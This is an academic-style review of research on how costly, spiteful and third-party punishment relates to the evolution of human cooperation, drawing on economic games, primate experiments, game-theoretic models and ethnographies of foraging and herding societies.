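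A small example shows why only a reputation for punishing defectors brings the punisher more help. If helping a partner costs 1 token and being fined costs 3, an opportunist will help a partner who he knows fines defectors, because helping costs him less than the fine. If he knows that she never punishes anyone, he will keep his token. If she has a reputation for fining people who help, he will refuse, because helping would cost him 4 tokens in all.

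This is a good answer to Rand and colleagues for communities in which people know how their neighbours behave. It also gives people a self-interested reason to punish. But it assumes that the main benefit of a reputation is getting people to cooperate. If a reputation for aggression also makes rivals give way over food, mates or land, people who attack cooperators might benefit too. The experiment in 16 cities can't show which effect is stronger, because none of the students could gain a reputation for punishing anyone.

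## The proposal that spiteful punishment came first, 2004–2018

People will pay to harm cooperators, and even strangers who have done nothing to them. Humans may therefore have harmed one another for other reasons first and only later used harm to enforce cooperation. Several researchers have proposed versions of this idea, but they use "spite" in different senses and make three separate claims.

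The anthropologist Frank Marlowe and his colleagues claim that people deterred cheats by getting angry at anyone who wronged them personally, and that this was enough to start human cooperation. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead suggest that harming others first evolved because it weakened rivals, and that people later used it to enforce norms. Forber and Smead have also built a model in which the presence of spiteful individuals makes fairness advantageous, although those individuals aren't enforcing anything. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

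### Anger at personal harm

Marlowe had the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, play the dictator and ultimatum games in 1998 and again in 2002, when he added the third-party game. He reasoned that if strong reciprocity explains human cooperation, hunter-gatherers should share equally and punish people who don't share equally with them or with others. But the Hadza gave little in both years compared with people elsewhere.

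Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2007), in *More ‘altruistic’ punishment in larger societies*, compared 12 societies from the project that Henrich and colleagues reported on in 2006. In the third-party game, the witness could pay a tenth of a day's wage to take three tenths from the allocator. The last column of the table gives the smallest share that an allocator could give, on average, without the witness fining him.

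| People | Country | Main livelihood | Typical local group | Smallest unpunished share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Tanzania | foraging | 33 | 6% |
| Shuar | Ecuador | gardening | 100 | 19% |
| Yasawa | Fiji | gardening | 104 | 5% |
| Sursurunga | Papua New Guinea | gardening | 215 | 10% |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | gardening and foraging | 230 | 4% |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | gardening and foraging | 242 | 31% |
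| Isanga | Tanzania | farming | 1,500 | 31% |
| Sanquianga | Colombia | fishing | 1,900 | 24% |
| Samburu | Kenya | herding | 2,000 | 19% |
| Maragoli | Kenya | farming | 3,067 | 33% |
| Gusii | Kenya | farming | 3,580 | 41% |
| Accra | Ghana | wage work | 2,000,000 | 26% |

Witnesses in larger communities generally demanded more for the recipient (a rank correlation of 0.69), and this held when the researchers controlled for world region. The Hadza figure may even be too high, since it falls to zero without several players who probably misunderstood the game.

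Marlowe and colleagues attribute the pattern to anonymity. In a small camp, everyone knows who cheats and can avoid him. In a town, people often deal with strangers whose reputations they don't know, so cheating is more tempting and the community needs bystanders who will punish it. On this view, police, judges and jailers are paid, full-time third-party punishers.

The Au and the Shuar punished more than expected for such small communities. Both had fought frequent wars until about 30 years earlier, and Marlowe and colleagues suggest that groups needing to recruit warriors also need to enforce norms. This explanation fits the models of competition between groups, but the team applied it only to the two exceptions and did not compare how much the other ten societies had fought.

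In their later paper on the "spiteful" origins of cooperation, Marlowe and colleagues also used the other two games, measuring generosity by dictators' gifts and second-party punishment by rejections in the ultimatum game. People in smaller societies gave less as dictators but were just as ready to reject low offers. They were also more willing to punish someone who had harmed them than someone who had harmed a stranger, while people in large societies were more likely to punish on a stranger's behalf. Marlowe and colleagues concluded that second-party punishment, driven by anger, is more universal than third-party punishment and is enough to explain the origins of human cooperation.

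The results count against the idea that all humans share an equally strong urge to punish on behalf of strangers. They give much less support to the claim about origins, and none to the idea that cooperation began in evolutionary spite. Marlowe uses "spiteful" to mean only that the victim did the punishing. In Henrich and colleagues' protocol, players knew that they would play once, with someone from their own village whose identity they would never learn. A responder who rejects 1 coin out of 10 ends up worse off in that game. But outside it, villagers know one another and meet again. If a man who had offered her 1 coin offered her 5 the next time, she would gain 4 coins for the 1 she gave up. Her anger would then have served her own interests, as Clutton-Brock and Parker's theory predicts.

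Rejecting an offer also differs from enforcing contributions to a common good. The responder decides whether the proposer gets anything, and she alone suffers from a bad offer. Personal anger may work well between two people, but it doesn't solve the problem of second-order free riders in a larger group. Marlowe and colleagues could reply that early humans cooperated largely in pairs, for example by sharing meat or exchanging favours. That may be right, but neither paper tests whether second-party punishment made people in small societies cooperate more.

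The dictator game may also underestimate sharing in these societies. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* explains that Hadza people often ask for food or take it. The games only allow the owner to give. A man who keeps most of a researcher's money may still share most of his meat because his neighbours insist on it.

Present-day societies are also an uncertain guide to the past. Of the societies in the table, only the Hadza live mainly by foraging, as all humans did before agriculture, and most of the other small ones grow their own food. The evidence about ancestral foragers therefore rests largely on one people, whose neighbours farm and herd. The games may also miss third-party punishment that takes other forms. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*,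 found evidence of third-party punishment more often than of punishment by victims in ethnographic records from 60 mostly nonindustrial societies.

### Harm for competitive gain

Unlike Marlowe's angry victim, who responds to a wrong, a rival may do harm simply to get ahead. Jensen argues that spite may help motivate punishment, alongside the wish to see wrongdoers suffer. He connects this with human "hyper-competitiveness", which he thinks may matter as much to our social life as our readiness to cooperate.

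Forber and Smead present a historical version of the idea in their Undark essay for general readers. They suggest that people first harmed others for belonging to a particular group or sharing some trait, and that later societies co-opted this behaviour to enforce cooperation. Co-optation means that something that evolved for one use takes on another, as when feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm, later helped birds to fly.

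If punishment began as harm aimed at rivals, we have no reason to expect it to fall only on cheats. Forber and Smead think this would help to explain why people punish when it does no good, punish some groups more than others, and often punish out of proportion to the offence. It could also explain why people use punishment to keep others subordinate. As an example of third-party punishment, Marlowe and colleagues describe a man among the Taliban who punishes an unrelated woman for uncovering her head.

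These facts fit other histories equally well. Boyd and Richerson had already shown that punishment can sustain any rule, however it began. An angry person may also punish too much without having inherited the habit from ancestors who attacked their rivals. Forber and Smead also mention the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in which poisoning other strains is connected with how common cheats are, cheats being cells that fail to make a shared compound for collecting iron. The example shows that harm and cooperation can be linked in a species without norms, but it is little evidence of which came first in humans.

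The proposal also needs to explain how harm aimed at rivals came to fall on free riders. Rivalry itself could be part of the explanation. In the public goods game, the free rider ends each round with the most tokens, so people who attack whoever is ahead will mostly attack free riders, even if they don't care about fairness. If this happened often enough, free-riding would no longer be an advantage, and people might come to regard the attacks as deserved. But the same people would also attack a hunter who had done well by his own efforts.

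In a summary of a talk on the same subject, Forber and Smead also acknowledge that harmful behaviour can originate and spread only under precise conditions. They describe the choice between an altruistic and a spiteful origin as a dilemma, with problems on each side. This is fair, because altruistic punishment and spite both leave the actor worse off. Competitive punishment avoids this difficulty if the punisher gains by it, but then the origin is selfish rather than spiteful.

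### What chimpanzees and capuchins do

If our ancestors harmed rivals for competitive gain before they had norms, other apes might do the same. Jensen had tested this on captive chimpanzees several years before his review. In the earlier of two studies, a chimpanzee could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got nothing either way. A spiteful chimpanzee would have sent the food to the empty room, and an altruistic one would have sent it to its neighbour. According to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), the chimpanzees showed neither tendency.

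Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, tested a stronger provocation. A caged chimpanzee faced a sliding table of food and could pull a rope to collapse the table, putting the food out of everyone's reach. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* reports that the chimpanzees almost never did this while they were eating. When a second chimpanzee pulled the table away to steal the food, the victim collapsed it half the time.

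Softpedia's *Chimps don't have it* gives a rate of 30% both when an experimenter moved the food out of reach and nobody else got it, and when the experimenter moved it to another chimpanzee. Only theft increased the rate, to 50%. Losing the food was frustrating, but the chimpanzees apparently cared who had taken it, not whether another animal now had more than they did.

This supports Marlowe's claim better than the idea that harm began as competition. An animal that retaliates against thieves may deter them, and it doesn't need norms or a dislike of others' success to do so. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes second-party punishment as common in many species.

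Punishing on another's behalf, known as third-party punishment, looks much rarer. Katrin Riedl tested whether chimpanzees would punish a thief who had stolen from another chimpanzee, and they never did, even when the victim was a close relative, according to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*. Riedl's result suggests that humans developed third-party punishment only after their ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If so, second-party punishment, in which victims punish those who wronged them, probably came first.

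Unlike chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys collapse the table of a partner that merely has more food, as Hathaway (2016) reports in *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*. Capuchins are much more distant relatives of humans than chimpanzees are. Evidence from these two species isn't enough to tell whether chimpanzees lost a tendency that the common ancestor of capuchins, chimpanzees and humans had, or whether capuchins and humans developed it separately.

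The experiments are also a narrow test of rivalry. Chimpanzees compete for rank, and *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that animals often use second-party punishment in struggles over dominance. A chimpanzee that does not react when a neighbour happens to get fruit might still attack a male who threatens its rank.

### Fair offers in a spiteful population

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, asked what happens when spite itself is common. They used a simplified ultimatum game. With a pot of 10 coins, a proposer either splits it equally or keeps 9. Every individual plays once as proposer and once as responder, and follows one of four strategies:

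- An exploiter keeps 9 coins as proposer and accepts any offer as responder.
- A spiteful player also keeps 9 coins but rejects a 9–1 split when someone else proposes it.
- An easy-going player offers 5 coins and accepts anything.
- A fair-minded player offers 5 coins and rejects a 9–1 split.

The table gives what the player named on the left earns in total from the two games against each type of partner.

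| | Exploiter | Spiteful | Easy-going | Fair-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 10 | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Spiteful | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5 |
| Easy-going | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair-minded | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Strategies that earn more become more common. If everyone meets partners at random, spiteful players die out, because they never do better than exploiters and sometimes do worse. Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting points. About 71% ended with only exploiters, and the rest with a mixture of easy-going and fair-minded players.

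Forber and Smead then made individuals meet unlike types more often than they would by chance, which they call negative assortment. In a population split equally between two strategies, players meet the other type half the time if meetings are random. If a fifth of meetings must be with the other type and the rest are random, the share rises to 60%.

This can rescue the spiteful players. Suppose that nearly everyone is an exploiter and a few are spiteful. A spiteful player almost always meets exploiters and earns 9. An exploiter earns 10 from another exploiter but only 1 from a spiteful player. If r is the share of meetings that must be with a different type, the exploiter's average is about

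10(1 − r) + 1r = 10 − 9r.

This falls below 9 when r is more than 1/9. Above that point, spiteful players spread and a population of exploiters can't last.

Fair offers survive because they are the best response to a spiteful partner. Against such a partner, an easy-going player earns 6 coins, an exploiter earns 1 and another spiteful player earns nothing. Rejecting a 9–1 split costs the proposer 9 coins and the responder 1. Rejecting an equal split would cost each of them 5, so a spiteful player would gain no advantage by it. But where most players are easy-going, keeping 9 coins earns the most, so the population settles at a mixture of spiteful and easy-going players.

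The next table gives the outcomes for different amounts of negative assortment. In the simulations for the last column, one newcomer in a thousand took up a strategy at random.

| Meetings that must be with another type | Ended with only exploiters | Ended easy-going and fair-minded | Ended spiteful and easy-going | Fair offers overall | Fair offers with random newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
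| 0% | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% | 6% |
| 15% | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% | 27% |

When random newcomers make unfair offers, easy-going players act as second-order free riders. They gradually replace fair-minded players, and exploiters then take over because nobody resists them. After that, only spite can maintain many fair offers.

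The resulting fairness is only partial, and it leaves everyone poorer. At 15%, the formula in Forber and Smead's appendix implies that about 54% of the mixed population is spiteful and that the average player earns 7.6 coins from the two games. Exploiters in a population of their own earn 10 coins, because they take turns doing well and never destroy the money.

The spiteful players also don't enforce a norm, since they make the same unfair offers that they reject. Forber and Smead therefore distinguish this behaviour from punishment, which they think of as harm directed at people who violate an expectation. They suggest that this kind of spite could later have become a basis for punishment, but their model doesn't include that step. In the UCLA Institute for Society and Genetics' *Fairness 'can evolve through spite'*, Forber attributes fairness to our worry about meeting someone spiteful.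 People may have that motive, but the players in the model have no expectations or worries, and inherit or copy strategies that have done well.

Real people may sometimes follow something like the spiteful strategy. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, compared people's behavior as responders and as dictators in two large experiments. Some of those who rejected unfair offers divided money fairly as dictators, while others kept it for themselves. The match isn't exact, because the spiteful players in the model never make fair offers, whereas a selfish dictator might make one as a proposer for fear of rejection.

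### How often people would have met unlike types

The argument also depends on where the negative assortment came from. Forber and Smead mention that early humans lived in small groups. For a lone spiteful player in a population of N, the negative assortment is 1/(N − 1), the same size as the negative relatedness in Hamilton's theory. It exceeds 1/9 only if N is less than 10. A Hadza camp of 33 people is too large unless proposers keep more than 97% of the pot. Even in a population of nine, the spiteful player succeeds by weakening her own competitors. That would count as selfish in Patel, West and Biernaskie's *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (2020).

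In a large population, a fixed rate of meeting unlike types leads to odd results. If one player in a thousand is spiteful and the rest are exploiters, each exploiter must meet a spiteful player in more than a ninth of its encounters, so the few spiteful players must have far more encounters than the exploiters do. Forber and Smead acknowledge that the fixed rate is an idealisation and may be unrealistic for some kinds of assortment.

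Dealings with outsiders are another possible source of negative assortment. Forber and Smead point out that people treat members of their own group differently from others. But a meeting between two groups counts as negative assortment only if the groups follow different strategies. If both contain the same mixture of exploiters and easy-going players, meeting more outsiders doesn't increase negative assortment. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, later found that costly harm can also emerge when people's connections change along with their behaviour, through features of these networks that a simple measure of assortment misses.

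### Why fairness is not yet cooperation

Even if spite did produce fair offers, that does not show that it produced contributions to a public good. Contributions increase the total amount of money, whereas fairness in an accepted offer only changes how the same 10 coins are divided.

A fair offer also protects the proposer, because rejecting an equal split is expensive for the responder. In the usual public goods game, a spiteful player can pay 1 token to deduct 3 from either a contributor or a free rider. Contributing therefore protects a player only if spiteful players prefer to attack free riders, and nothing in the ultimatum model implies that they would.

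The result doesn't extend to every game about fairness. In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously state how much they want, and both get nothing if together they ask for more than there is. Forber and Smead report that fair division in this game benefits from people meeting their own type more often, which is the opposite of what helps in the ultimatum game.

Ten years earlier, the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Redouan Bshary had modelled spite without connecting it to fairness. In *Evolution of spite through indirect reciprocity* (2004), bystanders are less likely to attack individuals they have seen harming someone. Suppose a woman gives up 1 token to make a stranger lose 3, and an onlooker who would have made her lose 3 leaves her alone as a result. She ends up 2 tokens better off than if she had not attacked, even though the stranger had done nothing to her.

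Reputation sustains the harm, and nobody has any reason to become fairer or more generous. By the lifetime definition, her attack isn't evolutionary spite either, because it benefits her in the end. But the model shows that harm can last without serving cooperation. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, by contrast, only a reputation for punishing defectors is beneficial.

### Evidence that would separate the claims

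If Marlowe's claim is right, people should punish those who are likely to wrong them again, and the offender should treat them better afterwards. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish for personal gain or to maintain group norms. Wherever the two theories made different predictions, participants behaved as the personal-gain theory predicted. For instance, they did not direct punishment at people with a reputation for breaking norms. This supports Marlowe's claim, but it concerns how the disposition to punish works in people today, and that disposition could have benefited their ancestors in ways other than deterring cheats.

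If punishment began as competition, people should punish those who are better off than they are even when nobody has done wrong. Laboratory games usually can't separate competition from deterrence, because the free rider is also the richest player. A better experiment would make some free riders poor and some contributors rich, then record whom people fine. Competitive punishers would fine the rich contributors, while those trying to deter free riding would fine the poor free riders. Comparing more species could help show whether competitive punishment came first. If most apes harmed others merely for having more, competitive harm would probably be older than human norms, and chimpanzees would be the exception.

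Forber and Smead's model makes the more unusual prediction that as people meet unlike types more often, fair offers should first become more common and then less common, and many people who reject unfair offers should make unfair offers themselves. An experimenter could test this by controlling who meets whom and letting players copy successful strategies over many rounds. A positive result would show that the process can work in people, but researchers would still need evidence that encounters in ancestral groups followed this pattern to show that it mattered in our past.

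Records of real disputes that include what happened next would be the most useful evidence for testing claims about punishment in small communities. Deterrence is a good explanation of the punishment if offenders usually treat their victims better afterwards, but competition is a better one if offenders carry on as before and punishers gain rank.

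## Punishment outside the laboratory, 2005–2023

Few records of real disputes include what happened next, and those that do contain less costly punishment than the experiments suggest. Baumard (2010), in *Has punishment played a role in the evolution of cooperation?*, reviewed the anthropological literature and concluded that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats, and instead avoid them and find other partners. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, went further and questioned whether people who punish on their own initiative, at their own expense, sustain cooperation in any real community. The journal published his article with replies, several by the researchers he was criticising.

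### Two readings of the experiments

Guala accepts what he calls the narrow reading of the laboratory experiments, that they show people dislike free riders enough to pay to hurt them. On the wide reading, the games also reproduce what sustains cooperation in villages and hunting camps. He argues that supporters of strong reciprocity often treat evidence for the narrow reading as evidence for the wide one. Two of them had written that altruistic punishment may have been common in foraging bands for the first 100,000 years of modern humans' existence. When Guala checked the works cited for such claims, he found laboratory experiments, an evolutionary model and ethnographic surveys that did not support the claims.

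Guala distinguishes the absolute cost of punishing from the relative cost. The absolute cost is what the punisher loses after counting any later benefit, and the relative cost is how far she falls behind people who left the punishing to her. In the four-player game, a contributor who spends 4 tokens to reform a free rider more than recovers them in the next round, so she bears no absolute cost. But she stays 4 tokens behind the other two contributors. If the three had split the 4 tokens equally, none of them would have fallen behind.

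Punishment has an absolute cost if it leaves the punisher worse off overall, which is hard to explain by self-interest. It has a relative cost if the punisher ends up worse off than others in the group, and selection within the group can then act against punishers even if they gain overall. Supporters of strong reciprocity had defined it as a willingness to punish at a net material loss, so showing that people scold, fine or expel cheats isn't enough to confirm it.

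### Sanctions among foragers

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner (2005) made the most systematic search for losses to punishers, using ethnographic records of the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in the Kalahari. As Guala recounts, she analysed 171 episodes of punishment, most of them purely verbal. About 8% of the episodes, or roughly 14, had bad consequences for the punisher. Physical confrontations occurred in 2% and never caused serious injury. None of the episodes that went badly for the punisher was about sharing or free-riding, and people mostly ignored shirkers.

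Wiessner cautiously interpreted the results as favouring strong reciprocity. Guala counts almost no material loss from punishing, because he excludes broken relationships and the loss of a member whom the group had driven out. That seems too strict, since in a camp of 25 people, one fewer hunter means less meat, and a former friend may refuse help in a bad season. Gabrielle Adams and Elizabeth Mullen make a similar point in their reply to Guala, noting that whistle-blowers often suffer reprisals at work and that people trust habitual gossips less. However, nobody measured what the Ju/'hoansi gained by criticising one another, so the 171 episodes can't show whether critics lost overall.

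A famous case from the Mbuti of the Congo shows how such disputes can go. The Mbuti hunt by placing their nets in an arc while the women drive animals towards them. Colin Turnbull described in 1961 how a man named Cephu, dissatisfied with his place at the edge, secretly set his net in front of the others' and caught the first animal to flee. The other hunters noticed and mocked him on the way home. At a meeting in the camp, one of the headmen quietly suggested that he leave if he was too important to hunt on equal terms. Cephu's few families couldn't hunt successfully by themselves, so he apologised. The others then took all his meat, even what was in his wife's cooking pot. Later someone brought the family food, and Cephu joined the others at their feast.

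This was punishment, but it had little in common with the public goods game. Cephu faced most of the band at once and couldn't retaliate. Nobody destroyed anything, and the punishers ended up with more meat than before. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm adds in his reply to Guala that Cephu's own followers stood aside. They were his relatives, so their reluctance isn't evidence of how willing they would have been to punish somebody else, even though they would count as second-order free riders in a model.

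### Is punishment rare because it works?

Several critics replied that successful punishment is hard to observe. If people expect others to punish cheating, few will cheat, so an anthropologist will see little punishment even if the threat of it sustains cooperation. Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr pointed out that most drivers get only a few traffic tickets in their lives but still drive more carefully to avoid them.

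In his reply to Guala, Simon Gächter supported the argument with an experiment in which 17 groups of three played a public goods game for 50 rounds. Players used 14.2% of their opportunities to punish in the first half of the game and 5.1% in the second. In a typical group, nobody punished anyone after the eighteenth round and everyone contributed everything, so an observer who arrived in the twentieth round would have seen cooperation without punishment.

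The argument is sound, but it explains why punishment is rare only where offences are also rare. It doesn't explain why people leave offences unpunished. The Ju/'hoansi have shirkers, whom they mostly ignore, and the Hadza told Marlowe that they usually deal with lazy or stingy people by moving away from them. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to know what share of offences people punish, which ethnographic reports seldom record.

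Tim Johnson replied that a field experiment had already shown the effect of a threat. Before an American election, researchers told some citizens that they would later send their neighbours a record of who had voted. Turnout rose by about 8 percentage points, a 27% increase over the rate among people who received no such message. This shows that people behave better when others will find out how they behaved, but not that they feared costly punishment. The prospect of embarrassment would be enough to produce the effect, and the neighbours didn't have to do anything.

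### Staged offences

Because offences are rare, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis staged their own. In an experiment that Nikiforakis describes in his reply to Guala, they broke a rule 300 times in a central Athens underground station, either by dropping litter or by standing on the left of an escalator, where people expect to walk past. The bystanders didn't know they were being studied.

| | Violations that a bystander punished |
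|---|---|
| Littering | 4% |
| Standing on the left of the escalator | 19.3% |
| Both together | 11.7% (35 of 300) |

The littering result is surprising because the rule against littering was the better established of the two. People who answered a questionnaire said they worried that the offender would turn on them, and they thought litterers more likely to do so. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that someone who tells a stranger to move over on an escalator can then walk past, while someone who scolds a litterer gains nothing. If so, many of the escalator rebukes were attempts to clear the way and had little to do with enforcing a norm for others' benefit.

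The woman in the park is therefore unusual, at least by Athenian standards, but her rebuke might help to keep the park clean. If one litterer in 25 is scolded, the risk will deter a calculating person who finds a scolding more than 25 times as unpleasant as a walk to the bin, as many people would. Nikiforakis doubts that so small a risk explains why most people in the station kept to both rules, since many learn as children not to litter, but he thinks it may deter some. In a laboratory game that allowed long feuds, he and Dirk Engelmann found fairly high cooperation even though players punished extreme free riders no more often than cooperators.

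Bystanders can also punish an offender by withholding help. Raihani and Bshary cite later field research by Balafoutas and colleagues in which people did this instead of actively harming offenders. Withholding help saves effort, and the offender can hardly retaliate against somebody who only failed to assist him. But an offender who simply goes without help may never learn that he has been punished or what he did wrong, so withholding it is a poor way to improve his conduct.

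Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, asked 687 Japanese adults about a real offence that they had witnessed but that was not directed at them. Only a minority had intervened, many of them by doing something like calling the police, which the researchers did not count as costly punishment. Because respondents chose which incidents to report, the survey can't give a reliable rate of intervention, but it suggests that bystanders who want to act often leave it to people whose job is to intervene.

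In a separate experiment, Konishi and colleagues told some students that most earlier participants had strongly condemned an offence, and told others that it had been thought fairly harmless. The first group became angrier about the offence and more willing to fine the offender. The fines were imaginary, but the result helps to explain how people might join in punishment without first working out who else will take part, since each person's anger rises with how strongly others seem to condemn the offence.

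### Gossip, avoidance and compensation

What people do instead of punishing alone usually costs them less, though for different reasons.

Gossip protects the person who passes it on, because the target often doesn't know who started it. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues argue in their reply to Guala that gossip warns others about a cheat and deters people who worry about their reputations. In a study of Chaldeans (a Christian community with roots in Iraq) living in Detroit, people openly criticised one another over small matters such as recycling but dealt with serious ones behind the offender's back. But gossip can ruin an innocent person as easily as a guilty one, since nobody has to defend the accusation to the target's face.

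People who avoid a cheat give up whatever he contributed but also stop losing to him. Baumard thinks avoiding cheats in this way explains much of human cooperation. If people can choose their partners, a reputation for fairness brings better ones, and nobody needs to punish on behalf of the group. The argument works well where people can easily leave, but less well for farmers. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, a family that leaves its village also leaves its garden and depends on its hosts for food for several months. People in larger societies may also have less chance to walk away, which is another possible reason, besides anonymity, for Marlowe's finding that they punish more on behalf of strangers.

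When a group expels an offender, all its members lose his work, so no individual punisher falls behind the rest. But somebody still has to propose the expulsion and risk making an enemy. Cephu's case suggests that a credible threat of expulsion may be enough.

Compensation transfers wealth to the victim, whereas a fine in the laboratory destroys it. A victim who spends 4 tokens pursuing an offender and recovers 12 is 8 tokens better off, and so has a selfish reason to press the claim. In a reply to Guala, Baumard notes that stateless societies set compensation by the harm done, with more owed for a killing than for stolen animals or ruined crops. In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield studied justice among the Mentawai, who live by gardening and foraging on an Indonesian island. Outsiders helped the two sides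 reach a settlement but rarely punished the offender themselves. A mediator can prevent a feud without harming anybody and may earn the gratitude of both families.

Communities can also pay people to punish. Between about 1200 and 1800, many villages in the Italian region of Trentino adopted written charters for their common pastures. Casari studied more than 200 of these villages. Their charters appointed guards who could fine anyone misusing the land and keep a third of the money, so catching offenders became profitable. The charters also barred families from selling their grazing rights, which gave each family a long-term interest in the pasture. Guards fined outsiders much more often than villagers. Ostrom had found similar arrangements around the world, usually with a gentle reminder for a first offence and heavier penalties only for repeat offenders.

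Setting up such a system takes time and argument, but Guala points out that this happens only once, whereas strong reciprocators must bear the cost of punishment every time somebody offends. He takes the charters as evidence that successful communities remove this cost instead of relying on people willing to bear it. Casari, less convinced, reports in his reply to Guala that two people had recently cut down 1,800 young grapevines overnight in the region he studied, the latest of several such attacks in the same community. He considers this costly punishment. It may well be, but the culprits were unknown, and without knowing their motives one could equally call it spite.

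### Punishment that the community authorises

The strongest evidence against Guala comes from the Turkana, East African herders who have no central government and raid other peoples for cattle. A man who hangs back or deserts has a better chance of coming home alive and can still share in the benefits of a successful raid. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) studied 88 raids by parties of several hundred men, most of whom were neither close kin nor everyday companions. Some men deserted or showed cowardice, and their communities punished them with beatings and fines.

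Mathew, Boyd, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson describe how this works in a reply to Guala. People discuss whether the man has done wrong. If they decide he has, men of his own age group beat him, although he may not have harmed them personally. Punishing him takes time and may damage valuable friendships. The case therefore shows third-party punishment in cooperation among hundreds of people, which Krasnow's simulations and the theory of repeated dealings explain least well. It doesn't show how much of the cooperation depends on the beatings, because warriors also want cattle and the respect of their companions, and nobody has compared Turkana raids with and without punishment.

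The Turkana punish together and only after a public decision, so the case also supports part of Guala's argument. Bowles and colleagues accept that more serious punishment is usually collective, but say Guala was wrong to think strong reciprocity required it to be uncoordinated or very costly. They define punishment as costly whenever the punisher's loss, however small, exceeds her private benefit. Joseph Henrich and Maciej Chudek concede more in their reply, agreeing that small societies do not maintain their norms through uncoordinated costly punishment. They note that in their own cross-cultural experiments, communities of fewer than about 50 people did little or none of it.

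After these concessions, the dispute is mostly about whether small costs matter. Guala thinks they hardly matter for designing institutions, since it is sensible to keep the cost of punishing low anyway. They matter a good deal for an evolutionary explanation. If the Turkana who beat a deserter lose even slightly by doing so, self-interest can't explain why they take part, and something else must make up the loss. If they gain respect or avoid criticism by taking part, altruism isn't needed to explain it. Nobody has measured these gains and losses closely enough to say which is true.

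Comparisons across many societies are better evidence of which punishments exist than of who loses by imposing them. An ethnographer may record that elders whip thieves without recording how many thieves escape or whether the elders lose anything. Garfield and colleagues' survey of 60 societies, which found more evidence of third-party punishment than of punishment by victims, therefore does not necessarily contradict Baumard and Guala, though it seems to. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Erik Ringen and colleagues, 2023) later compared 131 mostly non-industrial societies. Penalties to reputation were associated with egalitarian societies that did not store food, and material penalties with societies that did. This makes sense, because people who store nothing have little to confiscate.

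### Executions and human temperament

Killing an offender is the most dangerous punishment to carry out, because he will resist and his relatives may take revenge. Boehm nevertheless found reports of execution in 24 of 50 foraging societies that he considered similar to those of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. The table, from his reply to Guala, gives the number of societies in which people reportedly executed someone for each offence. Some societies are counted under more than one offence.

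| Offence | Societies |
|---|---|
| Malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Breaking a taboo and endangering the group | 5 |
| Behaving as a tyrant in some other way | 3 |
| Incest | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Adultery | 2 |
| Betraying the group to outsiders | 2 |
| Other "serious" or "shocking" acts | 2 |
| Theft | 1 |
| Cheating when sharing meat | 1 |
| Premarital sex | 1 |
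| Not specified | 7 |

Only two entries concern theft or cheating, so execution does little to explain why people share food. Boehm thinks the main purpose of execution was to stop individuals from dominating everyone else.

Foragers had ways of limiting the danger of revenge. In a smaller sample of ten societies, Boehm found six in which the group asked a close male relative of the offender to kill him, often in his sleep. The dead man's family was then unlikely to take revenge, since the killer was one of them. The executioner still lost a kinsman, while everyone else benefited and lost nothing. Elsewhere the precautions failed. Bowles and colleagues describe two cases among the Aranda of central Australia in which relatives of an executed man killed the young men the elders had sent to carry out the sentence.

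The primatologist Richard Wrangham built a theory of human temperament on such killings in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). If groups repeatedly killed their most violent men over thousands of generations, people inclined to lose their tempers would have left fewer descendants. Humans would have become calmer in everyday life while remaining capable of planned killing, which execution requires. As evidence, Wrangham points out that people fight within their groups far less often than chimpanzees do. He also notes that modern humans have smaller faces than their ancestors did and that male and female skulls differ less than they used to, changes that resemble those in domesticated animals.

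A rough calculation suggests that even rare executions could have had this effect. Suppose each generation killed the most aggressive 1% of men before they had children, and half of the variation in aggressiveness was inherited. Average aggressiveness would then fall by one standard deviation in about 150 generations, or less than 4,000 years. A man with the original average level of aggressiveness would by then be more aggressive than about five men in six. If four fifths of the executed men had already had all their children, the same change would take nearly 19,000 years, which is still short by evolutionary standards.

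The more serious difficulty is that the calculation depends on groups killing the right people. Malicious sorcery is the most common offence in Boehm's table. Some accused sorcerers may have terrorised their neighbours, but others may only have been unpopular, or happened to be nearby when a child fell ill. Boehm warns that his sample contains many Inuit and Australian societies, which may exaggerate the importance of sorcery. A fierce reputation may also have helped a man gain more wives before he was killed. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues found execution somewhat more often in socially stratified societies, which would be surprising if its main use was to keep people equal.

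The skulls don't show why people became less aggressive. Women may have preferred calmer men, or calmer people may have been better at working together and raising children. Wrangham's theory also requires that people could already plan a killing in secret and trust one another to carry it out. Execution might therefore have strengthened a temperament that had begun to evolve for other reasons. The theory is plausible, but nobody has found evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

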